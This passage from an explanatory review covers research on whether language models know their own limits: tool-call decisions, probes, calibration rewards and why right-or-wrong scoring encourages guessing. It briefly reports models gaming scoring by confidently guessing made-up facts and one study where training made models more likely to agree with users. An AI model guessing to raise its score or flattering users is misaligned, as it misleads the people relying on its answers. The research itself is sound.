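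When Cheng and colleagues did ask for an estimate, most of their models gave poor ones and mostly acted in line with them, as Barkan and colleagues' models did. A model may therefore contain information that predicts its failures, leave much of it out when asked about its abilities, and still act consistently with its answer. This reading is plausible, but the studies used different models and tasks, and nobody has tested it on the same models.

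*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) suggests that a model can act on an estimate of its confidence without first writing it down. A model first answered multiple-choice questions with no option to abstain, which let the researchers measure its confidence. They used this measure to analyse its choices when the same questions included that option, and altered its internal values to see whether its choices changed. They conclude that confidence drives abstention.

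Tool calls may depend less on the model's confidence because the prompt also affects them. According to *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026), the long instructions around a request make the model inclined to call a tool by default, and the content of the request can then suppress that tendency. If so, the model can make a needless call because the request didn't suppress the tendency enough.

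### Does reasoning first help?

If models act on what they have written, it might help to have them reason about whether they need a tool. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, using six Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters. The tasks involved calculations, facts, and procedures with many steps, such as tracing what a program does. Each type had easy, medium and hard versions. The hard factual questions were about invented events and people, so no model could have learned the answers.

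Without special instructions, Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced needless calls but also necessary ones. Reasoning first helped the Qwen models avoid some calls on easy tasks, but they still skipped calls they needed on hard ones. The Llama models did much worse when they reasoned first, with Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy falling from 83% to 48%. They wrote that they were going to call a tool and then never produced a valid call, which looks more like trouble with the required format than poor judgement.

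*A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools* (2026) reports a similar trade-off. Turning on reasoning almost eliminated needless tool calls but increased missed ones, and no wording of the prompt avoided this.

One reason may be that models partly decide before they reason. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, could predict from a model's internal activations whether it would call a tool, sometimes before it had written any reasoning. Altering those activations reversed the decision in 7 to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the reasoning that followed often justified the new decision.

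### Letting a probe decide

Another remedy is to let a probe influence the decision. MeCo, which Li, Li and colleagues (2025) describe in *Adaptive Tool Use in Large Language Models with Meta-Cognition Trigger*, does this without retraining the model. The Huawei researchers built the probe from the difference between a model's internal values when it was prompted to show strong awareness of its abilities and when it was prompted to show weak awareness.

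The model outputs "yes" or "no" to indicate whether it needs a tool, and the probe scores that first word. Correct replies tend to score higher than wrong ones when the word is "yes" and lower when it is "no". MeCo therefore uses a separate threshold for each word to determine whether to trust the reply.

With a short prompt, MeCo raised Llama-3-8B's accuracy at deciding whether to use a tool from 58% to 74% on Metatool, a set of tool questions. Setting a threshold on the probability of the word "yes", which needs no probe, reached 63%. MeCo's advantage over this simpler method was often smaller. On questions about whether to search for information, for example, MeCo scored 76% and the threshold 75%. Training Llama-3-8B on 4,000 examples helped more than the probe, raising accuracy on Metatool to 81%, and adding MeCo brought it to 82%.

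MeCo's tests also provide little evidence of whether a model recognises its own limits, because the correct decision was the same for every model. For example, a question about recent news needed a search, but one about whether the Earth orbits the Sun didn't. A model could do well by learning which kinds of request usually need a tool.

Sun and colleagues, like Cheng and colleagues, based their probe on each model's own failures. Its AUROC for predicting when a model needs a tool was 0.89 to 0.96. Their method uses the probe's prediction to begin the model's response with a short statement that it can manage alone or that it needs a tool, then lets the model continue. This relies on models' tendency to follow what is already written, but replaces the model's own estimate of its need with a better one.

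On average, this cut tool calls by 38% and accuracy by 1.7 percentage points. The change in accuracy varied widely between models, with Llama-3.1-8B losing about 10 points and Llama-3.3-70B gaining about 5. On Qwen3-4B, Sun and colleagues also compared the probe with the model's own judgement of whether it could do the task without tools. At about 0.76 tool calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the model's judgement.

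The probe may still be relying partly on how hard a task looks, and Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't rule this out. When they trained a probe only to separate easy tasks from hard ones, it came fairly close to the original at one setting, with 82.2% accuracy against 84.8% for a similar number of calls. The original probe also did less well on six sets of ordinary search questions, where its AUROC was between 0.68 and 0.80 without retraining.

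Probes can also help correct models that call tools too rarely. *ASA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Lazy Agent" failure, in which a probe can detect the need for a tool almost perfectly but the model doesn't call one. Adjusting the internal values of Qwen2.5-1.5B raised its F1 score for tool use, which reflects both missed and needless calls, from 0.18 to 0.50.

### Training on reasons

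*SMART* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that changes the model itself. The researchers had GPT-4o break questions into steps, mark whether each step needed a tool, and explain why. A question might combine a fact that rarely changes, such as which company Tim Cook was associated with, and one that changes often, such as that company's newest chip. The researchers then trained five Llama and Mistral models on these worked examples.

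Tool calls fell by 24% on average, and performance rose by 37% compared with the best alternative. On maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B went from 1.9 calls per question to 0.9, and its accuracy rose slightly. But on vague requests, where the useful tool was asking the user for missing details, four of the five models made more calls after training. This was an improvement, because the untrained models had often gone ahead without the details.

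Much of the overuse remained. On a set of school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B used tools needlessly on 66% of the questions before SMART training and 38% after. On harder maths problems, the figure hardly changed, from 35.6% to 35.2%. The training data may be partly responsible. Qian and colleagues removed every question that needed no tool, so the models never saw an example in which the best choice was to use none. The labels also came from GPT-4o and existing answers, not from tests of what each model could do alone.

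Two later methods use reinforcement learning. *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026) repeatedly tests what the model knows during training, because fixed labels go out of date as the model learns. *Act Wisely* (2026) rewards a model for using fewer tools only when its answer is right, so it can't gain by skipping a search and guessing. Its model's rate of redundant tool calls was 2%, compared with 98% after standard training.

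## What do models learn when trained to recognise their limits?

A reward for skipping unnecessary searches can change how often a model searches without making it better at judging what it knows. Some researchers instead train this judgement directly, by teaching models to decline questions they can't answer or to state how likely their answers are to be right. Ordinary training works against these methods because it rewards guessing.

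### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models go on making up facts because of scoring that rewards guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right on each of 100 questions can expect 10 points by guessing and none by declining to answer.

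"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks. Nine mark answers only as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates answers from 1 to 10, and its guidelines suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing made-up facts.

Benchmarks influence training indirectly, because developers favour methods that raise benchmark scores. The link is closer for reasoning models, because developers usually train them by reinforcement learning with the same right-or-wrong scoring as the reward.

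Some errors start earlier, when a model learns to predict text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one person's from other people's. Kalai and colleagues prove that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model trained only to predict text should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea comes from Alan Turing, who used the number of things seen exactly once to estimate how many remain unseen. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities roughly match real frequencies, which prediction training encourages. A program could avoid these errors by answering only from a database and a calculator, and replying "I don't know" to everything else.

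Post-training could teach a model to hold back when it doesn't know an answer, but scoring answers only as right or wrong discourages this. In May 2025, researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, a computer scientist, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Their remedy is to change the scoring and explain it in the question. The question tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is

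p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. If t is 75%, a wrong answer costs 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains 0.2 points on average by answering, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. This removes the incentive to guess, but to benefit from it a model needs a good estimate of p for each question.

### Llama 3 and the questions it got wrong

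In 2024, Meta tried to teach its Llama 3 models which questions to decline. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes the aim as a model that would "know what it knows". The procedure had five steps:

1. Take a passage from the text that Llama 3 had trained on.
2. Have Llama 3 write a factual question about it.
3. Have Llama 3 answer the question several times.
4. Have Llama 3 grade the answers, using the passage to check whether they were correct and also judging whether they were informative.
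5. Where the answers were consistently informative but wrong, have Llama 3 write a refusal, and train the model on that instead.

Karpathy recommended Meta's work as an example to follow when fixing failures such as miscounted letters. Its main strength is that the training examples come from the model's own failures, whereas SMART relied on GPT-4o's opinion of which questions needed a tool. Meta's rule also picks out the most harmful errors, which are detailed answers that are consistently false.

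We can't tell from a refusal whether the model has learned to detect when it is making something up, or only that questions about obscure people usually deserve a refusal. Tests by Cheng and colleagues give some reason to doubt that it has learned the first, since Llama-3.1-8B always replied that it didn't need a search engine, even when it did. But their factual questions were about common misconceptions and may be very different from the ones Meta used.

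### A reward for honest confidence

Refusing is all or nothing, while a percentage can tell a user how far to trust each answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to give such percentages by changing the reward. The model gives an answer and a confidence q between 0 and 1, and receives

reward = c − (q − c)²

where c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score, the squared gap between confidence and outcome. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the formula with the two extremes: a right answer given with full confidence earns 1, and a wrong answer given with no confidence earns 0. A wrong answer given with full confidence earns −1.

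If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

Multiplying this out leaves 2pq − q², which can also be written as

p² − (q − p)²

The squared gap is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise, so the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its true chance of success. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% gives an average reward of 0.36, while claiming certainty gives 0.36 − 0.16 = 0.20. Since p² rises with p, the model can also increase its reward by finding better answers. Raising its chance of success from 60% to 80%, and stating it accurately, would raise the average reward from 0.36 to 0.64.

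A model could also be perfectly calibrated by giving nonsense answers with zero confidence. Under this reward it would score zero, which is less than the p² it could expect from giving its best answer with honest confidence. Nonsense could score higher if the penalty were the logarithmic score, another standard way to reward honest probabilities. If the model's best answer had a 50% chance of being right, the expected reward for honesty would be 0.5 + ln 0.5, or about −0.19, which is worse than the zero for nonsense. The Brier score avoids this because its penalty never exceeds 1, the reward for a right answer.

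The reward doesn't teach a model to decline, because a guess with a 10% chance of being right, labelled as 10%, still earns slightly more than zero on average. The model keeps guessing, but users can tell from its stated confidence which answers are guesses.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs, mixed in with irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two needed paragraphs in a third of the questions and both in another third, so the model often trained with missing evidence. For each question, the model reasoned, answered, analysed what might be wrong, and then gave its confidence.

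The table compares this model with the original, one trained only to be correct, and the correctness-trained model when a separate model judged its answers. The unfamiliar questions come from six other sets, including trivia, maths and science. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and success rate, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Familiar, accuracy | Familiar, calibration error | Familiar, AUROC | Unfamiliar, accuracy | Unfamiliar, calibration error | Unfamiliar, AUROC |
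|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Trained to be correct | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Trained to be correct, with separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Trained with calibration reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse on unfamiliar questions, and the new reward made it much better with almost no loss of accuracy. But the researchers acknowledge that the average gap, 21 percentage points, is still large.

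The comparison with the model trained only to be correct makes the new method look better than it should, because that model was never trained to state its confidence. The researchers had to add a sentence to its output to get a number. The separate judge is a fairer comparison, and its calibration was close to the new method's. The new method's clearest advantage over the judge is its AUROC of 0.68 on unfamiliar questions.

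Much of the gain on familiar questions came from stating the right average confidence. The trained model's Brier score on these questions was 0.21, while a model with the same accuracy that always gave 62% confidence would have scored about 0.24. The trained model had learned to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones only modestly well.

Asking for reflection did little to improve calibration without the new reward. The model trained only to be correct had a calibration error of 0.37 on familiar questions, which fell only to 0.34 when it had to analyse its uncertainty first. The model trained with the new reward had an error of just 0.09 even when the researchers told it to skip the analysis.

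A second experiment used 15,000 maths problems. The model's calibration error was 0.10 on maths and 0.25 on unfamiliar questions, compared with 0.26 and 0.49 for the model trained only to be correct. On maths, the separate judge did equally well on calibration and better on AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). In another version, the model first imitated 500 analyses of uncertainty written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. This lowered the error on unfamiliar questions to 0.18, but accuracy on them fell from 50.9% to 43.8%, possibly because the model lost some of its earlier knowledge.

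The trained models could still contradict themselves. When a model answered the same unfamiliar question differently on different attempts, its confidence in those answers often added up to more than 100%, although only one could be right.

### Is reinforcement learning the problem?

Three researchers at Amazon blame reinforcement learning for much of the overconfidence in current models. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, measure confidence from a model's token probabilities instead of a stated number. For multiple-choice questions they use the probability of the chosen option relative to the others. For open questions they ask the model whether its answer is correct, and calculate

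confidence = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

This is close to the P(True) measure of Kadavath and colleagues, but it leaves out the probability of all other words.

The type of training could matter. Suppose a model is trained to judge whether its own answers are right, on a kind of question where 60% of them are and it can't tell which. In supervised training, the correct verdict is "Yes" for 60% of the answers and "No" for the rest, so the model predicts the verdicts best by giving "Yes" a probability of 60%. If it instead earns a point for each correct verdict, saying "Yes" 60% of the time would be correct in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of cases, while always saying "Yes" would be correct in 60%. The reward therefore pushes the probability of "Yes" towards 100%.

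Xie and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B in three ways on the same data from seven tasks, including trivia, school maths and sorting news articles. Preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives averages over the seven tasks.

| Additional training | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| Supervised | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
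| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| Preference training | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

Qwen3-4B had already been through reinforcement learning, so the researchers recommend a short round of supervised training afterwards as a repair. This works best when the model trains on its own correct solutions. On school maths, training on the dataset's solutions cut accuracy from 92.5% to 83.1%, while training on the model's own raised it to 94.6%.

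Damani and colleagues also used reinforcement learning, and it improved calibration once the reward depended on confidence as well as correctness. The fault therefore seems to lie in what the reward measures. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that changing the reward improves calibration, because the two studies also measured confidence in different ways.

Xie and colleagues then used the model's confidence to decide when to look something up. The model first answered a trivia question from memory, and a program retrieved documents if the model's confidence was below a threshold. Before the supervised training, most confidences were close to 0 or 1, so raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions looked up only from 25 to 31%. After the training, the same change increased the share from 2 to 84%, which gave the researchers much finer control over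 how often the system looked things up. With a threshold of 0.7, the system looked up 58% of the questions and got 95% of the accuracy gain it would have got by looking up all of them. The program makes the decision, so the method doesn't depend on the model acting on its own confidence.

The training data included all seven tasks, so these tests used new questions from familiar tasks. The researchers warn that the confidence may be unreliable on other tasks.

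### Accuracy near the training data, consistency elsewhere

If trained confidence gets worse on unfamiliar questions, it would help to know what it is based on in those cases. Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer investigated this in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026). They trained ten small open models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families to predict their own accuracy before answering multiple-choice questions on science and other academic subjects, medicine, and arithmetic. The models had to answer without written reasoning, so that success depended mostly on what they knew.

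For each question, the researchers read off the probability that the original model gave to every option. They defined its accuracy as the probability of the correct option, and its output consistency as

1 − H / log M

where M is the number of options and H is the entropy, a measure of how spread out the probabilities are. Consistency is 0 if all options are equally likely and 1 if the model always picks the same one. Suppose a model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each. Its consistency is 0.88 whichever option is correct, but its accuracy is 0.97 if the favourite is right and only 0.01 if it is wrong.

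The training followed the design of P(IK), adding a probe at the end of the network to make the forecast and slightly adjusting the model itself. It rewarded forecasts only for being close to the true accuracy. Testing used whole topics that were left out of the training data, such as ophthalmology, physiology and skin diseases in the medical set.

Before training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy on the test questions, with an average correlation of 0.04. After training, the average was 0.73, and the correlation rose for every model and every set of questions. The two averages aren't fully comparable, because the first comes from percentages the models wrote and the second from the probe.

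On medical questions, forecasts by one model, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with the consistency of its outputs (0.94) than with its accuracy (0.81). The forecasts were about right for questions that the model reliably got right, but far too high for many that it reliably got wrong. With four options, the forecast never fell below 25%, the rate expected from guessing, although the model's accuracy on many questions was much lower because it kept favouring the same wrong option.

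On arithmetic, the forecasts instead correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84), so they did identify sums that the model would reliably get wrong.

Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the test questions resembled the training questions. The arithmetic test was multiplication by a one-digit number, and the training had included harder multiplication as well as easy addition and subtraction. No other area of medicine resembles ophthalmology that closely. To check this explanation, they tested every trained model on every set of questions. The table shows the forecasts' average correlation with accuracy minus their correlation with consistency, so a negative number means that the forecasts followed consistency more closely.

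| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Arithmetic | +0.23 |
| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | Any set | −0.13 |

Training on arithmetic therefore didn't give the models a general ability to detect their errors. The same pattern appeared in individual questions. The further a question was from the training data, the closer the forecast tended to be to consistency and the further from accuracy.

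Early in training, the forecasts followed output consistency on both the training and test questions. With more training, they came to match the models' accuracy almost perfectly on the training questions, but they still followed consistency on the academic and medical test questions. In arithmetic, the forecasts began to follow accuracy almost immediately, probably because arithmetic questions are so alike.

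### Why confident errors go unnoticed

Yax and colleagues compare output consistency to first-person knowledge and accuracy on a topic to third-person knowledge. Consistency is a property of the model's own state, which the model can access for any question. The model learns its accuracy on a topic from its record, much as an outside observer could. The comparison is helpful, but the researchers didn't test an outside observer. The same questions tend to be hard for different models, so another model's consistency might predict a model's success about as well as its own does.

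A good forecaster without access to the truth would also rely on how consistent the model's answers are. If a model holds a false belief as firmly as a true one, nothing in its state distinguishes them. More consistent answers are more likely to be right on average, so the best forecast rises with consistency and stays above the rate for guessing. The probes learned to forecast this way, even though training penalised them for every confident error.

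Such a forecast can still be very useful. A correlation of 0.81 with accuracy on unfamiliar medical topics is high, and low consistency would show that DeepSeek-V3 was guessing Kalai's birthday, since its answer changed each time. Checking consistency wouldn't catch the error of the Qwen model that kept answering "12" for lists of eleven items. Liu and colleagues cite research that found high-certainty errors across many models and tasks, so such cases are not rare. People may have the same weakness. Yax and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people's confidence in what they had seen followed the consistency of their judgements more closely than their accuracy.

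The probe sits at the end of the network, where the values directly determine the probabilities of the answers, so it could have been copying consistency from there. To test this, the researchers repeated the training with the probe halfway through the network. The average correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but the forecasts still followed consistency on academic and medical questions. They mostly lost their special ability to follow accuracy in arithmetic, which may depend on information that forms only in the later layers.

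The trained versions could no longer answer questions, because the adjustments served only to produce forecasts. A developer would need to keep the original model for answering questions and run the trained version alongside it. The experiment therefore shows what information training can extract from a model's internal values, but not how a working chatbot would behave. The models were also small, compressed to save memory, and unable to reason in writing. Written reasoning might expose some confident errors, for instance by letting a model check a claim against other facts it has learned.

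### Matching self-descriptions to behaviour

*Position* (Pres, Li and colleagues, August 2026) proposes training models on sets of related responses and scoring how well the responses agree. Self-knowledge would be one part of this much broader training goal. The paper notes that developers usually score each response on its own, but many failures are visible only when responses are compared, such as when a model changes its answer to suit a user's stated opinion. The paper argues for a research direction and reports no new experiments.

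The related responses can include a model's descriptions of itself. If a model writes that it would refuse one request but not another, a developer can send it both and check. Binder and colleagues' self-prediction training was an early version of this. Training can then change either the description or the behaviour so that they match. A model that wrongly says it spells words out before counting their letters could learn to say that it doesn't, or it could learn to spell them out.

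In this scheme, advance confidence is a description of future success. The developer asks the model for its chance of answering correctly, collects many answers to the same question, and compares the stated chance with the share that were right. Pres and colleagues note that this requires an outside source of correct answers, which the model can't supply. Agreement between a model's predictions and its answers wouldn't by itself solve the problem of confident errors, because a model could predict that it will answer "12", then answer "12", and still be wrong.

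The paper also discusses how the training could go wrong. A model might avoid contradicting itself by becoming too cautious to say much of use, so the researchers would combine the new score with ordinary rewards for helpfulness. Strict consistency might also hurt performance on tasks where the right response depends on context. They cite one study in which consistency training made models more likely to agree with users, the opposite of what its designers would want.

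### Training on letters

For questions about letters, researchers have mostly trained models to answer correctly rather than to recognise when they can't. Conde and colleagues gave models extra training on counting the r's in words and then tested them on 7,790 other words. The models made fewer mistakes, and they also improved on the letter "m", but not on "a". Xu and Ma taught Llama 3 to count a given letter, but the training made it worse at counting all the letters, which suggests that such skills don't spread easily to other letter-level tasks.

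*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* gives a model better access to the letters in its tokens. This removes part of the limit tokenisation imposes, but doesn't teach the model to recognise what remains.

Reasoning training has probably done the most to improve models' answers to questions about the letters in words. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK", telling it to answer only if it knew and to give just the number. It answered 2 or 3 in ten attempts. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote the word out letter by letter and correctly counted one. Rewarding right answers can teach a model to spell words out without training it to predict when it would fail.

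No published study appears to have trained a model to predict its own errors on letter-level tasks. Such training would be easy to set up, because a short program can generate any number of questions and check the answers. A researcher could train a model to predict whether it will count the letters in a word correctly without spelling it out, then test its predictions on different tasks, such as finding a word's fifth letter or writing a sentence without the letter "e". If the findings of Yax and colleagues apply here, the predictions would be accurate for counting and similar tasks. On less similar tasks, they would depend on how consistently the model gives the same answer, so they would miss the mistakes it makes every time.
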